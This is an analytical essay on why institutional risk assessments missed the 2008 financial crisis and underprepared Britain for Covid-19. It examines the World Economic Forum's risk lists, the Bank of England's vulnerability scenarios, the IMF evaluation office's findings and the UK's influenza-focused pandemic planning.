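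The asset-price entry was in the top band for economic loss, above $1 trillion. Capella (2007), in the AFP story *Risk To World Economy Rises From Climate And Disease*, read the chart as putting the entry's likelihood at the lower end of the 10–20% band. The same chart showed an oil price shock and a sharp slowdown in China as more likely but less costly. The Forum's later rankings put asset prices in the top five for both likelihood and impact.

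If the experts meant what the chart implies, they saw about a 10% chance of a collapse over the ten years to 2017, or about 1% a year. The estimate was not foolish just because the collapse happened soon afterwards, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. It was also high enough to matter. Over five years it is equivalent to about 5.1%, which would just earn a likelihood score of 4 on the current British scale, the same score as a severe pandemic.

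### What the asset-price entry left out

The full name of the entry was "Blow up in asset prices/excessive indebtedness". According to the short explanation beside it, house prices had doubled in real terms in most mature markets over ten years and were at record levels relative to incomes. Many experts feared "a major correction", with varying effects on consumption, economic growth and other asset prices.

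This described the trigger well. It also implied that a recession would follow because people whose homes lose value feel poorer and spend less. The Society of Actuaries' *Glossary of Risks* (2011), which updates the Forum's descriptions, defines the risk similarly, as a fall in the value of housing and shares that fuels a recession.

Banks were missing from that chain. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2009* (2009) describes what happened instead. Losses began in a small part of the American housing market. Financial firms had borrowed heavily, so falling prices reduced their capital. They lent less and sold assets, which pushed prices down further and caused new losses. After Lehman Brothers failed and the insurer AIG nearly did, credit markets stopped working properly, and by the end of 2008 most advanced economies were in recession together.

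Someone who took the 2007 entry seriously might have delayed buying a house, but the entry would have given them no reason to doubt that Northern Rock could raise money, or to ask which banks would lose most if borrowers defaulted on their mortgages.

The Forum's experts did consider financial contagion, but as part of a scenario about a new virus. In this scenario, one of three in the report, the virus emerges in Asia in early 2008, a large hedge fund fails, and investors' herd behaviour makes money scarce around the world while central banks improvise. Apart from the virus, this resembles what happened in 2008, and it is even closer to what happened in March 2020. In another scenario, high oil prices drive investors away, which bursts the American housing bubble. The fall in house and share prices leads households to save more, which begins to correct long-standing imbalances in the world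 economy.

So elements of the coming crisis appeared in the report, and they probably came up in the workshops too. The participants included Nouriel Roubini, an economist who had publicly warned in 2006 of a severe recession led by American housing, and Jon Danielsson, who had criticised the risk models that banks used. What they said there is not public, but little of this knowledge reached the published entry.

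The estimated scale of losses was also wrong. The top band started at $1 trillion and had no upper limit, but American households alone lost $19.2 trillion, according to a US Treasury figure cited in the World Economic Forum's *How have global risks evolved?* (2015). The 2007 report's only table of market losses, which Citigroup prepared for an oil shock, showed American shares falling 15% in three months. By January 2009, shares around the world had fallen by more than half on average. The table was not meant to describe a banking crisis, but the report gave readers no more severe estimate of market losses.

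Citigroup itself needed a rescue by the US government in November 2008.

### The editions of 2008 and 2009

The Forum has a reputation for having foreseen the crisis partly because people treat its successive editions as one continuous warning, although they appeared under very different conditions.

| Edition | The financial system at the time | Main financial warnings |
|---|---|---|
| January 2007 | House prices at record levels relative to incomes | A fall in asset prices that hurts consumption and growth |
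| January 2008 | Credit markets under strain since August 2007; Northern Rock already rescued | Mispriced risk, systemic financial risk, panic |
| January 2009 | Lehman Brothers gone; most advanced economies in recession | Further falls in asset prices, weaker public finances, a sharp slowdown in China |

Systemic financial risk became a main theme only in the 2008 edition. By then banks had been reluctant to lend to one another for months, and the Bank of England had lent to Northern Rock as a last resort. The 2008 edition deserves credit for seeing that the trouble could get much worse, but the danger itself was in the newspapers. (The British register, which came out later the same year, missed it anyway.)

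In the 2009 edition, the Forum wrote that its two previous reports had identified risks that then "materialized with huge consequences". It described the 2007 entry as the risk of a "global meltdown in asset prices", which is much stronger than the "major correction" that many experts had feared at the time.

Two later articles, both by writers with an interest in the reports' reputation, gave them more credit. In *9 years of the Global Risks report*, the World Economic Forum's head of media relations pointed out that asset prices had been among the top five risks a year before the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed. A 2015 article by a writer for the insurer Zurich, a partner in the reports since 2008, called the experts' consensus an "uncanny canary in the coalmine".

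The Zurich article also contains some evidence against its own verdict. A sharp slowdown in China was listed as a top risk every year from 2007 to 2010, but the writer concedes that it did not happen to the degree feared. Oil prices did rise steeply, from $60 a barrel in early 2007 to $145 in July 2008, but here too the experts had named the right category of risk and described a different event. The Forum had defined the risk as a steep rise caused by a major disruption of supply, while one cause of the actual rise was demand from China's growing economy.

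### Being listed and being anticipated

A long list of broad risks will almost always include some that later happen. If each of 23 risks had an independent 10% chance of happening within ten years, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.9^23, or about 91%, and on average 2.3 would happen. Picking out only those risks afterwards would make the list look impressive, whether or not its compilers had any special insight. To judge their skill, one would have to check every risk against the likelihood they gave it.

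To anticipate an event, a risk list has to describe its mechanism and size closely enough for somebody to prepare for it. By this standard, the Forum listed the crisis but anticipated only its beginning. In the terms used earlier for Britain's failures, it had the wrong scenario. It also proposed little action on asset prices. The 2007 report has detailed proposals for reducing the risks of oil shocks, terrorism, climate change and pandemics, but nothing as detailed for this one.

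A better description might not have changed much, because the Forum has no power over banks. It did propose that each country appoint a Country Risk Officer to rank risks across all ministries, much as a chief risk officer does in a company. Such an official might have included both Northern Rock and pandemic flu in one ranking in 2008. Howard Kunreuther, a Wharton professor who worked on the report's method, doubted that people respond well to warnings. He told Knowledge at Wharton (2007) that "all of us are myopic", and that firms often expect a precaution to pay for itself within two or three years.

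The Forum's entry was still much better than none. It drew attention to house prices and debt even though the same report called the short-term outlook for the world economy good. It could have prompted an official to ask which banks were most exposed to housing, which would have been a very useful question.

### How the Forum ranks risks now

The World Economic Forum has since replaced the small network's scores with a large survey. Its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) covers 33 global risks, which it defines as possible events or conditions that would harm a significant share of the world's economic output, population or natural resources. More than 1,300 experts from business, government, universities, international organisations and civil society answered the survey between 12 August and 22 September 2025.

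The respondents rate the likely severity of each risk over one, two and ten years. They also pick the one risk they think most likely to cause a global crisis in the coming year, and say how risks might lead to one another. The Forum combines their answers with a separate survey of over 11,000 business leaders about the dangers to their own countries, and with interviews and workshops that involved 161 experts for this edition.

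The survey ranks only the 33 risks the Forum has already defined, so a danger outside that list gets no rank, however many respondents worry about it. The rankings also go out of date quickly. Economic conflict between states rose eight places in a year to become the top risk for the next two years, after a year of rising tariffs, so recent news probably strongly influences the answers.

Respondents no longer give each risk a percentage. In 2007 a reader could compare an estimate such as "10–20% over ten years" with what happened. A severity rank is much harder to test, because it combines a guess about how bad an event would be with an unstated view of whether it will happen. The Forum says the report does not offer predictions. That is reasonable, but it makes any later claim to have foreseen an event hard to assess.

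An "asset bubble burst" ranks 18th over the next two years, up seven places, and 2% of respondents chose it as the most likely cause of a global crisis in 2026. The list also has separate entries for debt, inflation and economic downturn. None of the 33 risks is listed as a failure of the banking system.

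## Why financial authorities' own risk reports missed the 2008 crisis

The British register and the World Economic Forum's list covered everything from floods to terrorism, so it is not very surprising that they omitted the financial crisis or described only its first step. The Bank of England and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world economy and lends to countries in trouble, however, employed large staffs to look for financial dangers. Their economists identified and published most of the weaknesses that later mattered, but well into 2007 they also told readers that the financial system was sound.

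### How the Bank of England scored six vulnerabilities

The Bank of England introduced a new way of assessing risk in July 2006. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2006) covered six "vulnerabilities", and Haldane, Hall and Pezzini (2007) explained in *A new approach to assessing risks to financial stability* how staff had measured them. They finished the paper on 10 April 2007, four months before credit markets seized up.

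The Bank chose to list lasting weaknesses in the financial system, which Haldane and colleagues compared to geological fault lines, and to consider how severe a crisis arising from each might be. A national risk register instead lists the events that might happen. For the Bank, a list of possible shocks, such as an oil price rise or a corporate fraud, would have been very long, and most of its entries very improbable. Broad categories such as credit risk did not point to anything that somebody could fix.

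Staff took every vulnerability through the same steps. For British household debt, they went like this:

1. They described the weakness. Household debt had risen from about 100% of post-tax income in the mid-1990s to about 150% in 2006.
2. They chose a trigger, in this case a shock that slows the economy and pushes up inflation, in a moderate and a severe version. The severe one resembled the recession of the early 1990s, with unemployment reaching 10%, interest rates reaching 11% and house prices falling by 23%.
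3. They mapped how the shock would reach the banks. Borrowers default, the houses that secure their loans are worth less, banks earn less interest, and lenders charge the weakened banks more.
4. They estimated the cost to the major British banks over three years, compared with what the banks would otherwise have earned. For the severe version they got £10 billion of bad loans, £13 billion of lost income and £2 billion of extra funding costs. The total, £25 billion, was 16% of the banks' Tier 1 capital, the core funds that absorb losses.
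5. They judged how likely something at least as bad was within three years. They called the chance "low" if it was above 1 in 10, "slight" between 1 in 10 and 1 in 30, and "remote" below that. They judged the household scenarios slight.

The Bank used "slight" for probabilities between 1 in 30 and 1 in 10 over three years, which is about 5.5% to 16% over five years. Any risk in that range would score 4 out of 5 for likelihood on Britain's current National Risk Register, which is higher than the word "slight" suggests.

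The table gives the Bank's central estimates of the cost to the major British banks.

| Vulnerability | What happens in the severe scenario | Moderate | Severe | Severe, as share of Tier 1 capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk premia (investors accept little extra return for holding risky assets) | The extra return rises past its historical average, so asset prices fall | £6bn | £14bn | 9% |
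| Global imbalances | The dollar falls by 30% and American growth slows to 0.5% | £17bn | £34bn | 22% |
| Global corporate debt | A recession like that of the early 1990s, in every country where British banks lend | £15bn | £32bn | 21% |
| UK household debt | The same recession, in Britain only | £9bn | £25bn | 16% |
| Stress at large complex financial institutions | Defaults among 13 global banks and securities firms | £5bn | £33bn | 21% |
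| Infrastructure disruption | SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for payments, fails for two weeks | about £0.5bn | about £4bn | about 3% |

The last row adds up the separate costs that Haldane and colleagues gave for a SWIFT failure, and they thought their central estimate for it was probably too low. All the estimates had wide ranges, such as £21 billion to £45 billion for the severe corporate scenario.

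### How the estimates compare with what happened

Based on the percentages, the major banks had about £155 billion of Tier 1 capital, so no single scenario came close to wiping it out. The Bank also ran two scenarios in which one shock exposed several vulnerabilities. A global recession with rising inflation would have cost the banks about 40% of their Tier 1 capital, or roughly £62 billion, and a general fall in asset prices would have cost them about 30%, or £46 billion.

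The Bank's figure of £62 billion was reasonable as a rough measure of scale. From October 2008 the government put about £66 billion of capital into two banking groups, Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) and Lloyds. But the Bank's figure included profits that the banks it covered would fail to make as well as money they would lose. Those banks had earned about £40 billion before tax in 2005, or £120 billion over three years at that rate, so a £62 billion shortfall would still have left them comfortably in profit as a group. RBS alone lost £24.1 billion in 2008, although about two-thirds of that came from writing down the value of companies it had bought.

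The recession estimates were also large partly because staff assumed that central banks would raise interest rates to fight inflation. Haldane and colleagues noted that household losses would have been much smaller if rates had stayed constant. In the actual crisis the Bank cut its rate to 0.5%, which helped borrowers keep paying. British house prices fell by roughly a fifth, close to the severe scenario, but the banks still needed rescuing, so much of the damage must have reached them in other ways.

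The scenarios for financial markets were too mild. In the severe version of the risk-premia scenario, the extra yield on high-yield bonds (company debt with a low credit rating) rises from 2.8 to 7.3 percentage points, and shares fall by 22%. A comparable American measure passed 20 points in December 2008, and shares around the world lost more than half their value. The scenarios were too mild partly because staff defined "severe" as the path that their statistical model gave a 10% chance of reaching or exceeding. An outcome with a 10% chance is sensible to plan for, but it is much milder than a reasonable worst case. They also assumed that the model's errors followed a normal distribution, in which extreme movements are very rare.

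The dollar scenario included the right kind of event, a 16% fall in American house prices, but staff put the extra losses on household loans at only about £1 billion. They had estimated foreign losses from British economic variables, so a collapse in American housing could hardly affect their estimate of losses on loans to Americans. Haldane and colleagues called this "a clear limitation". The dollar rose during the crisis because investors treated it as a safe investment.

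### The links that the method left out

The most serious gap in the reports was their treatment of funding. Banks borrow much of their money for short periods and must keep renewing the loans. Bank of England staff assumed that a weakened bank could always renew them, though it would have to pay more. They put the extra cost at about £2 billion in each of the severe recession and dollar scenarios, and at nothing in the moderate ones. Northern Rock was making a profit and met its capital requirements when its lenders stopped renewing, so a method that measured danger by losses as a share of capital could not have identified it.

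The Bank's calculation also left out the further losses that follow when banks react to an initial loss. Staff assumed that banks would leave their balance sheets unchanged, because they could not foresee how each would react. But a bank that loses capital tends to sell assets. Suppose a bank has £100 of assets and £4 of capital, and wants to keep its assets at 25 times its capital. If prices fall by 1%, it has £99 of assets and £3 of capital, so it has to sell £24 of assets. If other banks do the same and prices fall another 1%, the bank loses a further 75p on its remaining £75 of assets and has to sell again.

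Its treatment of combined vulnerabilities had a similar weakness. The severe corporate and household scenarios, which use the same recession, cost £32 billion and £25 billion, or £57 billion together. The worldwide recession scenario, which combined them with parts of the dollar scenario, cost about £62 billion. The combined estimate was therefore close to the sum of its parts, with no allowance for one failure making another worse. Neither combined scenario, as Haldane and colleagues described them, included the failure of a large financial institution. Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, when credit was already contracting and house prices were falling.

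Staff used the price of insuring a large institution's debt to estimate its chance of default. If *S* is the price of insurance, as a fraction of the debt insured, and *D* is the fraction lost in a default, the price is fair when *p* × *D* = (1 − *p*) × *S*, where *p* is the chance of default, so *p* = *S* / (*D* + *S*). Staff assumed that *D* was 60% and got an average chance of default of 0.44%, which corresponds to an insurance price of a little under 0.27%. But the first vulnerability on the Bank's list was that markets might be charging too little for risk. If they were, the insurance was too cheap, and the estimate for large institutions, the fifth vulnerability, was too low. The severe version partly corrected for this by using prices from October 2002, a time of market stress, which gave an average of 3.5%.

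In April 2007 the Bank listed sixteen such institutions. By the end of 2008 Lehman had gone bankrupt, Merrill Lynch had hurriedly agreed to a sale, and governments had rescued RBS, Citigroup and UBS.

Haldane and colleagues disclosed the gaps. Their table of measured channels has empty rows for feedback effects and for disruption of market liquidity (the ability to sell assets quickly without a large loss), and they called liquidity a clear priority for future work. These caveats were weaker in the overview at the front of the published report. There, the Bank of England concluded in 2006 that the vulnerabilities, if they struck one at a time, were "unlikely to erode to any significant extent the capital base" of British banks. The Bank took this as strong support for the system's resilience, even though the estimate left out the worst channels.

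The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2007), published that April, began by calling the financial system "highly resilient", although five of the six vulnerabilities it tracked had grown in some respect since the previous July and only global imbalances had eased. The overview also described quite accurately what was about to happen. Banks were making loans in order to sell them, which weakened their incentive to check borrowers, and they could be stuck with the loans if buyers disappeared. Something like this had already happened in February in part of the American sub-prime market, which dealt in mortgages for people with poor credit records. The Bank treated this as a small example of what could go wrong in a more important market, such as corporate credit.

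The Bank did much better than the World Economic Forum at describing how a crisis could spread, but it lacked a believable estimate of how much the spread would add to losses.

### What the IMF's evaluators found

The IMF publishes twice-yearly reports on the world economy and on financial stability, and sends teams to assess its member countries, a process it calls surveillance. The fullest account of how this work failed is *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which operates independently of IMF management. The report covers 40 economies, counting the European Union as one, from 2004 to 2007. It draws on internal and published documents and on interviews with staff, management, board members and national officials. It examines whether the IMF identified the weaknesses that made a crisis possible, and what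 it told its members about them. It does not blame the IMF for failing to predict the crisis or its date.

Reviewers later found that the IMF had identified many of the risks before the crisis but emphasised few of them. Its Global Financial Stability Report had warned at various times about complacent investors and complex financial products that might be hard to sell. But these warnings appeared under reassuring headlines with no estimate of the scale of the problem, and the more cheerful World Economic Outlook dominated the IMF's public statements. In April 2007 the IMF expected world growth to stay strong and thought that global risks had declined. That August its management still called the outlook "very favorable".

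The IMF's country reports were worse. The IMF praised the light regulation of American and British finance and urged other rich countries to learn from it. In 2006 and 2007 it told Germany that its banks needed to innovate more, and told Canada that its cautious banks earned less than American ones. The evaluators noted that some of the rules the IMF wanted these countries to relax later helped protect them. Iceland's banking sector had grown from about the size of the national economy in 2003 to almost ten times that. The IMF nevertheless called the country's medium-term prospects "enviable" in its 2007 report, and an internal task force used the IMF's work on Iceland as an example of good financial analysis.

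The IMF's Vulnerability Exercise failed at a step that resembles the screening of candidates for a national risk register. The IMF set it up in 2001 so that departments could work together to identify the countries most at risk of a crisis. It covered only emerging economies, so it could not have given a warning about the countries where the 2008 crisis began. Some senior staff and board members proposed adding rich countries in 2003–04, but the IMF did not do so, and some senior staff later said that telling those governments would have been uncomfortable. After the crisis, staff applied a new version to data that had been available in 2006, and it rated the United States, Britain and Iceland as high risks. They had designed this version knowing what had happened, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems that including rich countries would have produced a warning.

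Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, warned of a serious crisis in a speech at a Federal Reserve conference in August 2005. He argued that pay in finance rewarded hidden risk-taking and that a loss of confidence could freeze lending between banks. He described such a crisis as unlikely but very costly. The IMF put the speech on its website but did not change its work programme or main reports in response.

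### Why staff did not give a clearer warning

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office gave several connected causes and admitted that weighing them was a matter of judgement.

Some of the reasons were intellectual. Most of the IMF's staff were macroeconomists, who study growth, inflation and trade, and they broadly agreed that markets would discipline large banks and that crises did not happen in advanced economies. The evaluators called this groupthink. They also thought that staff were too impressed by the expertise of American and British officials, and that after choosing a falling dollar as the main danger, staff noticed evidence for it and overlooked evidence of others. The standard economic models barely included banks. The IMF's stress tests of national banking systems usually left out second-round effects and sudden shortages of funding, as did the Bank of England's method.

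Other reasons were organisational. Country reports seldom drew on the financial stability report, and in one survey almost half the respondents in the country departments said they seldom or never used it. Departments commented on each other's drafts too late to change much.

Staff were also reluctant to disagree openly. Several senior staff thought strongly expressing a contrary view could "ruin one's career", while nobody suffered for a conventional view that turned out to be wrong. Some believed management would side with a large member country against its own economists. The evaluators found little direct political pressure on the team covering the United States, and thought self-censorship was the only political constraint that might have mattered much.

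Dominique Strauss-Kahn, then the IMF's managing director, called the failure to warn a "humbling fact", as Institutional Investor's *Financial crisis post mortem* reported. IMF staff also agreed with the main finding but disputed parts of the explanation. They said groupthink was "as much a description as an explanation", and thought they had probably considered the dissenting arguments but weighed them wrongly. They also doubted that hiring more financial experts would have helped, because most financial experts had missed the crisis too. The people the evaluators credited with foresight were mostly macroeconomists with doctorates from American and British universities.

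The two sides also disagreed about data. Staff said that they had lacked information on what banks held off their balance sheets and on how they were connected, and that supervisors had been unwilling to share it. The evaluators replied in effect that the IMF had ignored plenty of data it did have, on credit growth and household debt for example. They added that in April 2008 it had estimated financial losses of up to $1 trillion without any new access to data. (Senior officials in some rich countries called the figure alarmist.)

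Both are partly right. Without the missing data, nobody could say which banks would fail. The Bank of England had the same difficulty, with so little information on banks' trading positions that its staff had to infer the positions from published risk figures. But while missing data is a reason to say that the danger is unknown, it does not explain why the IMF told its members that the large banks were strong.

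### Who else missed it

In Britain, most people who did not face the IMF staff's unusual constraints also missed the crisis. For *Who saw it coming?*, Hindmoor and McConnell (2014) coded evidence from before Northern Rock collapsed: speeches by the Chancellor and Bank of England officials, reports by the Bank and the financial regulator, editorials in the *Times* and the *Financial Times*, banks' annual reports, credit ratings, share prices, parliamentary questions, select committee reports and the work of academic economists. They found that few people inside or outside government had recognised significant weaknesses in the financial system. They concluded that regulators and commentators had too much faith in markets and in securitisation (turning loans into tradable securities), which many people believed spread risk safely.

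This study's main strength is the range of its material. Editorial writers have no foreign governments to offend, and an investor who saw the crisis coming could have made a fortune by betting on it. If they missed it too, fear of displeasing superiors cannot fully explain why the authorities missed it.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is another useful comparison because it publishes full transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after five years. *Seeing Like the Fed* (2017), by the sociologists Neil Fligstein, Jonah Stuart Brundage and Michael Schultz, used these transcripts and found that committee members tended to interpret worrying facts positively and treat anomalies as normal. Members thought about the economy mainly in terms of macroeconomic theory, which made it hard for them to connect foreclosures, the securities built from mortgages, and the danger to the whole economy.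 Unlike the IMF's interviews, the transcripts were not affected by hindsight. But members knew the transcripts would eventually become public, so some may have kept their worst fears to themselves.

### Testing the explanations

When Queen Elizabeth II visited the London School of Economics in November 2008, she asked why nobody had noticed the crisis coming. The British Academy gathered economists, officials and others to discuss the question. In a letter to her in July 2009, it mainly blamed a "failure of the collective imagination" of many bright people to understand the risks to the system as a whole.

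The British Academy's letter mainly blamed a failure of "collective imagination", which, taken literally, is hard to reconcile with the documents. In 2005, Rajan imagined a freeze in lending between banks. In 2006, a background paper by IMF financial experts for talks on global imbalances warned that a large fall in house prices could produce many bad loans, and that risks banks had supposedly passed on might turn out to be concentrated and spread the losses. Nobody followed it up. The Bank of England wrote about forced sales in 2006 and 2007. The important word in the letter is therefore "collective", and it leaves open why institutions made so little use of what some of their own people had imagined.

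Weak models are part of the reason the reports missed the crisis. Bank staff put the risks they could quantify into the headline assessment and mentioned the rest as caveats. The macroeconomic theory that Federal Reserve committee members used had no obvious place for the trade in mortgage securities. But Rajan made the argument without an elaborate model, and the IMF produced its $1 trillion estimate within months of the first signs of trouble, so economists could do the analysis once they thought it was urgent. Models probably did more harm by reassuring people than by making the problem impossible to analyse.

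The effect of incentives is difficult to test, because staff interviewed after a disaster have good reason to say they were discouraged from speaking. The best evidence is a comparison between Britain and Ireland, which both had booming property markets and rising debt. The same unit of the IMF's European department covered both countries. Its staff warned that Irish banks were exposed to an overheated property market, but in Britain they discussed falling house prices only as a threat to consumer spending. They presumably had similar training and tools for both countries, so deference to a powerful member is a plausible reason for the difference. The Irish boom may also have looked more dangerous. The IMF's blunter warnings to emerging economies fit the same pattern, but deference does not explain why the newspapers and investors in Hindmoor and McConnell's study also missed the danger.

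Divided responsibility is an explanation that fits Britain best. The Bank of England had few direct powers over financial stability and relied mainly on publishing its views, while the Financial Services Authority set the rules on how much capital and liquid assets banks must hold. But the Federal Reserve both set interest rates and supervised the largest American banking groups, and it was also slow to see the crisis. Divided responsibility therefore seems to explain why nobody in Britain acted on the Bank's warnings better than it explains why those warnings were so mild.

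Hindmoor and McConnell's explanation covers the most cases, though none covers them all. They argue that officials and commentators believed large banks and modern markets could handle risk. Models gave little reason to doubt this, and incentives at the IMF discouraged people from questioning it. National officials who score non-financial risks may have similar beliefs about their own fields, for instance that hospitals or power companies can cope.

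### Warnings and false alarms

Nobody can say in advance when a crisis will happen, as defenders of the authorities often point out, but neither the Bank nor the IMF needed to. The Bank separated weaknesses from the events that might trigger them, and estimated probabilities over three years. Those probabilities now look defensible, if a little low, but its loss estimates do not. The IMF's evaluators also set timing aside.

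A stronger defence is that people who warn of disaster are usually wrong. In *No One Saw This Coming* (2009), Dirk Bezemer, an economist at the University of Groningen, looked for people who had foreseen the crisis. He counted only those who had published their prediction, explained their reasoning, linked a fall in property prices to a recession, and given some idea of timing. He found twelve, including Nouriel Roubini, Robert Shiller and Wynne Godley. Several had paid close attention to debt and to flows of money between households, companies and banks, which the standard models largely ignored.

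This shows that foresight was possible and suggests where to look. But Bezemer looked only for people who had predicted the crisis, so we can't learn from the study how many others made equally careful predictions of things that never happened. Even the twelve did not always time their warnings well. Godley had argued since 1999 that American private borrowing was unsustainable, and a regulator who acted on that immediately would have waited eight years for events to support the decision.

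The authorities also raised false alarms. The IMF's most persistent warning was that global imbalances would end in a rapid fall in the dollar, which did not happen. Its Vulnerability Exercise did better. Using data from September 2007, it rated every emerging economy that later asked for an IMF programme as having medium or high vulnerability. But flagging every country would have produced the same result, so judging the exercise also requires knowing how many flagged countries needed no help.

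Rare events make this problem worse. Suppose crises begin in 4 years out of 100, and a good forecaster raises the alarm before 80% of them but also in 20% of the quiet years. Over 100 years, the forecaster gives 3.2 correct warnings and 19.2 false ones, so only one warning in seven is right. Acting on the warnings may still be worthwhile if each response costs less than a seventh of the harm it would prevent in a real crisis.

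The evaluators recommended that the IMF err more often on the side of emphasising risks. The staff objected that this could produce routine lists of dangers that nobody takes seriously, and some national officials had already complained about a "laundry list of warnings" with no order of priority. How readily an authority should warn surely depends on what it is asking people to do. Telling banks to stop lending because of a one-in-seven warning would be very expensive, but asking every bank in April 2007 how long it could survive if its lenders refused to renew their loans would have cost almost nothing.

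## Pandemic planning before Covid-19

The financial crisis was missing from the British register, but from 2005 until Covid-19 arrived, officials ranked pandemic influenza as the most serious civil emergency the country faced. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, a health department briefing note put the chance of a pandemic at 3% a year and the deaths in a reasonable worst case at 750,000, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (July 2024). Covid-19 killed far fewer people, but Britain was still badly unprepared for it.

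### Two entries for infectious disease

Officials divided human epidemics into two entries. One was an influenza pandemic that would spread through the whole population. The other was an outbreak of a new disease such as SARS or MERS, both caused by coronaviruses. Officials expected doctors to contain it. The table gives the inquiry's figures for the 2016 classified assessment, which preceded the 2017 public register, and for the 2019 assessment, the last before Covid-19.

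| Scenario or event | People ill or infected | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza pandemic, 2016 | 30 million ill | 750,000 |
| New infectious disease, 2016 | 2,000–10,000 | 101–1,000 |
| Influenza pandemic, 2019 | 32.8 million ill | 820,000 |
| New infectious disease, 2019 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Covid-19 | About 70% of people in England infected by February 2022 | About 230,000 in the UK by the end of 2023 |

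The public 2017 register gave an even lower estimate for a new disease, of up to 100 deaths, according to *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023) by CLTR, a London think tank that works on extreme risks.

Covid-19 killed more than a thousand times as many people as in the 2019 scenario for a new disease, and a little over a quarter as many as in the influenza scenario. The comparison with influenza makes Covid-19 look milder than it was, because officials left the effect of any response out of that scenario, while the actual toll reflects lockdowns and mass vaccination. Modellers at Imperial College London estimated in March 2020 that an unchecked epidemic would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain, which is much closer to the influenza figure.

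The influenza numbers come from the Department of Health and Social Care's 2019 assessment, *Influenza-type Disease Pandemic* (2024), which the inquiry later released. The assessment assumes that half of a population of 65.6 million falls ill and 2.5% of those people die, which gives 820,000 deaths. Another 4% of the sick, or 1.3 million people, need hospital treatment, and a quarter of those need the highest level of critical care.

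Officials based their scenarios for a new disease in Britain on past outbreaks. Their 2014 entry, also among the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's documents, applied a 10% death rate from SARS to 2,000 cases, giving an estimate of 200 deaths. The Department of Health's *Risk assessment template* (2018) used the 2015 MERS outbreak in South Korea, which began with one traveller and led to 186 cases and 38 deaths. Officials assumed that Britain would have 200 cases and 40 to 70 deaths, that schools would stay open throughout, and that the outbreak would cost £6.9 billion, much of it from lost tourism. They also wrote that sustained spread of a new airborne disease was possible, and rated their confidence in the likelihood estimate as low.

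A gap this wide between two scenarios is reasonable in itself, because epidemics tend to be either small or enormous. The reproduction number, *R*, is the average number of people each case infects. If *R* is below 1, an outbreak that starts with one traveller has 1/(1 − *R*) cases on average before it dies out, so 2 cases at an *R* of 0.5 and 10 at 0.9. If *R* is above 1, the outbreak can grow until it runs short of people to infect. In the simplest model, an outbreak with an *R* of only 1.2 can infect 31% of a population with no immunity. The mistake was to assume that only influenza could cause an enormous epidemic.

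Officials also ignored countermeasures against influenza because their effect would depend on the virus, but assumed that infection control and basic contact tracing would stop a new disease. Anyone reading both entries would have concluded that influenza was unstoppable but a new disease was fairly easy to stop.

### Why nobody wrote the missing scenario

The screening rule against near-duplicates probably discouraged a third entry, for a coronavirus pandemic. Such a pandemic would also fill hospitals and keep people off work, so under the rule influenza already covered it. The rule leaves out what a government can do to slow each virus, which was the difference that mattered most.

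The assessment was also more definite than the expert advice behind it. In 2013 the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens told the health department that an outbreak like SARS was likely, but that it could not estimate likelihood or impact beyond that. The department then used SARS as its worst case, in a scenario with 200 deaths.

Experts in other Western countries also regarded influenza as the greatest danger, and the inquiry agrees that it still is. The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland followed the British assessment, so they provided no independent check on it. Scotland published its own assessment in 2018, but the main change was to replace the British population figures with Scottish ones.

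There was some reason before Covid-19 to consider pandemics caused by viruses other than influenza. The inquiry's report, Hallett's *Module 1* (2024), lists the "Russian flu" of 1889 to 1894, which killed 132,000 people in the UK and may have been caused by a coronavirus. Officials left it out when they estimated the likelihood of a pandemic, because they counted only the influenza pandemics of the previous hundred years.

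### What planners built for influenza

The health department published its influenza strategy in 2011 and never updated it. According to the strategy, it would almost certainly be impossible to contain a new virus abroad or on arrival in Britain. Local planners were to prepare for 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks. Healthy people were to carry on as normal for as long as possible, and the government would rely on voluntary compliance with its advice. Officials recorded in November 2018 and November 2019 that the strategy needed a "refresh", by which they meant a minor update.

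The stockpiles followed from this approach. *What does the leaked report tell us about the UK's pandemic preparations?*, a press article about the 2019 assessment copied on News Sniffer, reported that Britain held millions of doses of antiviral drugs, including Tamiflu and Relenza. In one variation of the influenza scenario, officials assumed that giving antivirals to everyone who fell ill would cut deaths from 820,000 to 328,000. The government also had a contract that let it order pandemic influenza vaccine in advance. The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, later reported that the stockpile of protective equipment included masks, gloves and aprons but no gowns, which the government's advisers had recommended adding in June 2019.

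Planners had little reason to build mass testing, because those working on influenza did not expect to contain the virus and those working on new diseases expected a few hundred or a few thousand cases. The 2014 entry allowed for following up 100 contacts per confirmed case. In February 2020 Public Health England, then the national public health agency, told the government's scientific advisers that it could handle about five coronavirus cases a week, with 800 contacts. At that rate, the 200 cases in the 2018 scenario would have taken 40 weeks to handle, so Britain was not fully ready even for a small outbreak. On 12 March 2020 the government stopped testing people with mild symptoms outside hospital, and eleven days later it announced a lockdown.

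Risk assessments between 2008 and 2019 repeatedly mentioned a national contingency plan for SARS, a coronavirus disease. The inquiry asked the government for the plan but received only a 2003 interim plan from one health agency and a 2014 internal document on MERS from its successor. The inquiry was "not therefore satisfied that such plans ever existed".

Exercises had the same bias. Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, simulated a pandemic that affected up to half the population and caused 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The UK government's *Annex B*, the exercise report, says it was set in week seven of the response. That timing suits a test of whether mortuaries and care homes can cope at the peak, but it leaves out the early weeks, when a government might still slow the disease. Health officials had rehearsed a MERS outbreak in February 2016, in the smaller Exercise Alice, and had asked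 for work on quarantine and on South Korea's response.

After its 2015 MERS outbreak of 186 cases, South Korea changed the law so that regulators could approve new tests quickly in an emergency. By early March 2020, its laboratories were testing more than 10,000 people a day. British officials, by contrast, had used the same outbreak as the model for a reasonable worst case.

### What the inquiry found

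The inquiry called the lack of a scenario for a coronavirus pandemic "a fundamental error" of the health department and the Cabinet Office. It concluded that SARS and MERS had made such a pandemic foreseeable, and rejected several departments' description of Covid-19 as a "black swan", an event nobody could reasonably have expected.

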